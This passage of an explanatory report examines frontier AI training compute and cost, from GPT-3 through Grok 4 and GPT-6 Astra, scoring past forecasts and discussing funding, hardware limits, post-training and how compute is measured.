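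Epoch AI inferred the number of chip-hours from vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how much larger the run was than Grok 3's, so this is the weakest part of the estimate. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 246 million chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 57% of an H100's rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision. That is somewhat above the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical. Either xAI ran its chips unusually efficiently, perhaps by using lower precision for some of the work, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

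GPT-4.5 cost roughly as much. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, days of training and hourly price per chip gives about $390 million. All the low values together give $130 million, and all the high values give $1.2 billion.

Nobody seems to have published a cost for training GPT-6 Astra. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the training would have cost about $880 million. If each dollar bought 49% more computation every year, as Epoch AI's chip data suggest, the cost would be closer to $550 million. However, rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, which supports a figure nearer $880 million.

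GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, on Lohn and Musser's preferred estimate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, cost rose about 107-fold in five years, or 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than Epoch AI's 3.5-fold a year, again partly because GPT-3 was so large for its time.

### Who paid

DeepMind could train AlphaGo Zero in 2017 because it belonged to Google, which had a profitable advertising business and made its own chips. OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, which could sell shares to investors but limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

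Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its main supplier of computing. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest more over several years, with news reports putting the amount at $10 billion. Microsoft still owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI's spending on computing was also revenue for its largest investor.

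After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, customers joined investors as a source of money. In 2024 OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion, and it spent about $6.8 billion on computation, of which $5 billion went on research and training and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Even if OpenAI had had no other costs, its revenue would have covered only a little over half of that spending, so investors were still paying for much of the growth.

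Companies have since spent far more on compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The power capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic has grown even faster from a smaller base. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

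Anthropic could do this partly because its annualised revenue (current sales scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Such growth would have been hard to imagine in 2018, when the largest training runs produced programs that played games.

The companies that develop models mostly rent their computers, so the chips are bought by others, mainly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large cloud companies. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and to use up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Some developers also rent from rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. The agreements cover about 325,000 chips, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng).

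### Did belief in the trend help to continue it?

Like Moore's law, the growth in training compute could have been partly self-fulfilling. If investors believe that larger training runs produce better models, they pay for them, and the trend continues.

Brockman and Amodei, who presented the 2018 trend, both went on to spend money on training compute, Brockman at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic, which he co-founded and runs. When OpenAI announced its new company in 2019, it justified the move partly by noting that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computation.

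But the 2018 finding was probably more a result of this belief than its cause. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post about its dispute with Musk, an early funder, that it had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of compute and that it would have to raise far more money. That was more than a year before Amodei and Hernandez published their chart. The chart may still have helped to persuade others.

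The timing is also evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect. The record for training compute stopped rising almost as soon as OpenAI published the trend, and when growth resumed it was less than half as fast. No company treated a 3.4-month doubling as a target the way chip makers had treated Moore's law.

Belief in the trend probably mattered most between 2019 and 2022, when OpenAI had investors but little revenue. By 2020 it also had scaling laws, which were better evidence than the trend line. After ChatGPT, companies could point to sales. Nvidia's AI-related revenue more than quadrupled in 2023, which the 2018 chart is unlikely to explain. The current construction boom still depends on expectations, about customers at least as much as about compute, because its buildings and chips have to earn back their cost over several years.

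### How the forecasts fared

The outcomes of several predictions described earlier are now known. The last row below comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, June 2018: five more years of doubling | 145,000-fold growth by June 2023 | 131-fold, to GPT-4 |
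| The 3.4-month doubling, extended from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4 |
| Carey, July 2018: a company keeping up with the trend | $20 billion for one run by early 2022 at the latest | about $0.5 billion in July 2025 |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | experiments never cost nine figures | $490 million, for Grok 4 |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | $490 million, for Grok 4 |

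Brockman's spoken forecast to Congress was far too high. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would mean 17 doublings, but the compute used in the largest known training run doubled only seven times. The forecast therefore overshot GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 1,100. His more cautious written claim, of substantial increases each year, was much more accurate. Compute grew 131-fold in five years, an average of 2.6-fold a year, though hardly any of that growth came in the first two years.

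Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 gives a training run with about 50,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Much of that error arises because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. Starting instead from Lohn and Musser's version of the trend line, which stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, gives about 900 times Grok 4's compute. At Grok 4's cost per operation, even the smaller run would have cost about $460 billion, which no one could have paid. The larger one would have cost $25 trillion.

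The more cautious statement by Amodei and Hernandez is harder to score. They warned only against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term. It did stop, but one outcome cannot show whether a forecaster should have been 60% or 95% sure. Their advice to prepare for much more capable systems has held up well.

Carey was right that the trend could not last, and his $20 billion was a ceiling, not a prediction of what any company would spend. Grok 4, the most expensive known run, cost about a fortieth as much. But he did not foresee how much total budgets would grow. OpenAI alone now plans to spend two and a half times his ceiling on compute in a single year. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach $20 billion in mid-2028 and Carey's government ceiling of $200 billion in the spring of 2030. That is about eight years later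 than he calculated for a 3.5-month doubling.

Lohn and Musser, the CSET researchers, were also right that growth would slow but not stop, but the prices they forecast were too high. Grok 4's cost works out at about $85 per petaflop/s-day, against the $450 they had assumed, so the price halved roughly every year and a half. The difficulty of coordinating many chips also held companies back less than the two researchers had expected. Within three years of their report, OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 on tens of thousands of chips.

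The most accurate cost forecast came from Epoch AI in January 2023, although its 90% interval was wide, at $55 million to $1.5 billion. The most expensive run Epoch then knew of had cost $3.3 million by its method, so the forecast implied a more than 100-fold increase in about three years. Extrapolating the trend in the largest systems was much less accurate. It put the cost of the most expensive run at only $80 million by the start of 2030, because the AlphaGo systems near the beginning of the trend made later growth look slow. Epoch's researcher suspected this problem and relied partly on judgement instead.

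It is too early to judge the second half of that forecast, in which Epoch AI expected costs to grow only about 1.6-fold a year after 2025 and one run to cost 1% of US GDP in 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. If its more recent trend of 3.5-fold a year continued, a run would reach that cost much earlier. If GPT-6 Astra cost between $550 million and $880 million, costs rose 1.1- to 1.8-fold in the 14 months after Grok 4, which fits the slower rate better. Compute rose about 1.8-fold over the same months, doubling every 17 months, which is close to the 13 months implied by Cotra's 2020 assumptions for the years after 2025. One model is weak evidence for either forecast, and a single large release from xAI could restore the faster trend.

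Forecasters who estimated spending and the price of computation separately generally did better than those who extrapolated the 2018 trend. Their estimates of both still had large errors, but estimating spending required them to consider who would pay.

### What limits the growth now

Runs cannot keep getting longer for much more time. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives the run more time, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r per year, a run of L years produces useful compute in proportion to

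L × e^(−rL)

The best length for a training run is 1/r years, where r is the combined annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

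The longest worthwhile training run depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. With Ho's estimate of tenfold progress a year, the same formula gives only 4.6 months, so GPT-4.5's run of three to five and a half months may already have been about as long as was worthwhile. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster, by building bigger clusters or spreading one run over several sites.

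A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest known one, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could in principle repeat Grok 4's training run in a week, and a run using its full capacity for three months would be 13 times as large as Grok 4's. Companies therefore already have the hardware for much larger runs than any they have announced. They hold back mostly because the chips are valuable for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

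This slack would not last long if training compute grew fivefold a year. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Hyperion, should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At that growth rate, a training run would by then be 56 times as large as Grok 4's and would take all of Hyperion about five months. The largest site would have grown only about 2.5-fold in the 14 months before that date, more slowly than training compute.

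Investment is the next constraint. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected in its median scenario that the cost of hardware for the largest training run would roughly triple each year, reaching $200 billion by 2030. After that, shortages of power and chips would slow investment growth to 20% a year. The 2030 figure would be $30 billion if AI progress disappointed investors and $1 trillion if they came to expect widespread automation. These sums cover whole clusters, which can be used for other work after the run, so they are not directly comparable with Grok 4's $490 million.

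Chip production limits the whole industry, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from 6-fold in 2023. The total stock has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The stock cannot outpace sales indefinitely, because a stock that depends on new sales eventually grows at the same rate as those sales.

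Training Grok 4 used about 0.2% of the chip-hours that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could supply in one year. Lohn and Musser had projected that a run on the 2018 trend line would use three years' worth. A company's total compute is a much larger share than a single run's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%.

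Those shares have been rising, which is how OpenAI could increase its compute about 4-fold a year while the world's total grew 3-fold. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow at those rates will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the total.

To keep quadrupling its compute after that, the industry would have to build chips and data centres far faster. If compute per dollar rose 49% a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, it expects the leading companies' compute to grow more slowly.

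## Whether the largest training run is still the right thing to measure

In their post for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez measured compute per model because they expected it to track how powerful the best models were. For several years it did. OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT, up to GPT-4. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

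GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold growth each year would have multiplied it by 56. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

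### Where the compute went instead

A developer can spend compute on a language model at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into a useful product, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Finally, the finished model uses compute every time it answers a question.

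Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods of reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the post-training would have cost another $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pretraining, and with the new methods it helped at least as much. The new methods also allowed a developer to spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and get about the same performance as the original $202 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

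OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and it needs high-quality problems that take time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

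Developers can scale up reasoning post-training with little extra compute only while it is small relative to pretraining. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling the pretraining.

Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and produces one token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2NT operations to write T tokens. Training it on D tokens takes 6ND. The two are equal when

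T = 3D.

GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so generating roughly 900 billion tokens of answers would have used as much compute as training it. That is 900 tokens, or about a page and a half, for each of a billion users. A reasoning model can write more than that in response to a single hard question.

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions, so one figure for training compute can correspond to several levels of ability, depending on how long the model may work on each problem. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models for customers, about a quarter of its compute spending. In 2025 it spent about half of its $16.3 billion compute budget this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Spending on running models for customers rose about 4.5-fold, while spending on research and training rose 1.6-fold. Some of the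 increase came from longer answers and some from having more customers, but the published figures don't separate the two.

### The return to larger runs in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon take a lot of compute and OpenAI was about to get many more chips. It was right. GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, said the company had used these chips for pretraining (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). The New York Times's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, is 4 to 14 times Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5. Josh You had told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027,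 so OpenAI came close a little early.

The larger run seems to have helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. 吕 reports that Astra also completes many tasks with less written reasoning. Both findings fit the idea that more pretraining can replace some of the compute a model uses while answering, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI improved its reinforcement learning at the same time and minutes are not a measure of compute.

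The size of the training run is a poor way to pick the best model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If Fable 5.1 is one of the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, Astra used at least nine times as much compute for an overall lead of two points, or about seven weeks of progress at the pace since late 2024.

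That "if" matters because an estimate in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* puts the training compute of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, at roughly 10^27 FLOP. The estimate assumes that Anthropic used 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their rated speed, and all three figures are guesses.

### How small a part the final run is

The final training run is also only a small part of a developer's research spending. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

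| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went on experiments, on generating synthetic training data, and on models that the companies never released. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each released model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. All three shares are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a carefully planned final run.

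The final run's share may have been higher in 2017. By Carey's estimates, it made up at least 30% of AlphaGo Zero's cost, though the comparison is between a single project and a company's whole research programme. If the share has fallen, total research compute has grown faster than the compute used in the largest runs.

GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at final runs would wrongly conclude that the company had cut back on compute.

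If the final training run takes a small share of a company's budget, other companies can also copy the model for much less than it cost to develop. Denain and Wu suggest that followers need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### What outsiders can still find out

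Amodei and Hernandez could work mostly from published papers and ask the researchers, but developers of leading models now disclose much less. Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. It rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gives no figure for eight of the models. The entry for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet relies on benchmark scores and a remark by Amodei that training had cost "a few $10M's".

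Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. In a test on DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method is unsuitable for reasoning models because the compute they use while answering also raises their scores. Researchers also can't use these estimates to check whether compute predicts performance, because the method assumes that it does.

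Estimates from hardware avoid this circularity but still depend on assumptions about the training run. Suppose OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. The run would have used 8 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI does not seem to have published the run's length, utilisation or number format.

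Epoch AI gives each record in its main database one of three confidence grades, each corresponding to a 90% interval. The table's last column converts the possible error into months of growth, assuming growth of fivefold a year.

| Grade | True value may be higher or lower by | Typical basis | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | reported figures, or known hardware with an assumed utilisation | 8 months |
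| Likely | 10 times | an important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 26 months |

By their stated aim, the 2018 estimates would be in the top grade. GPT-4's is in the bottom one.

Even with better disclosure, analysts would still have to decide what counts as training. In reinforcement learning for language models, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, much of the compute goes into producing attempts to learn from. Two estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ 250-fold, probably because only one includes the self-play. The same choice matters more for language models as they use more reinforcement learning. If a small model learns from synthetic data written by a large one, the small model's total could also reasonably include some of the compute that went into the large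 one.

### What could replace it

The most obvious alternative is a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. xAI had the least compute of the five but had trained the largest known model. Total compute is also easier to estimate than a secret training run. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's 1.7 million from the power capacity the company had disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gave 1.6 million.

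These totals include the chips that serve customers, so a forecaster would need to separate out research compute, which is the better measure for judging how long companies can afford to keep scaling. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that spent $20 billion on a training run would spend about $200 billion on research compute. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, companies would reach a limit on their research budgets nearly two years sooner than the cost of the run alone suggests. But research compute doesn't help with comparisons to the brain, which depend on the compute used to train a single model.

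For those comparisons, a forecaster could adjust training compute for algorithmic efficiency. This adjustment would explain how GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4.5 with fewer operations. Cotra's thresholds require it because they assume the algorithms of 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an example, based on a guess that the largest runs will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Models that use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token would double the effective gain to 30-fold, but a shortage of training text might reduce it to 20-fold.

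Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough. Over five years, Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 10, and Ho's estimate of tenfold a year multiplies it by 100,000. These results differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is more than the roughly 3,000-fold growth in training compute over five years at fivefold a year. Effective compute is the right quantity for a threshold argument, but a forecast that uses it should have a much wider range of dates than one based on raw FLOP.

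Measuring capability directly avoids the assumption that compute drives it, because a forecaster can extend the trend in test scores without knowing how developers achieved them. This is the best way to learn whether AI is still improving, but forecasters can't use the scores alone to foresee a slowdown caused by a shortage of money or chips. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

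It is also unclear what score would amount to AGI. At Astra's launch, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Two months later, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two on Epoch's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
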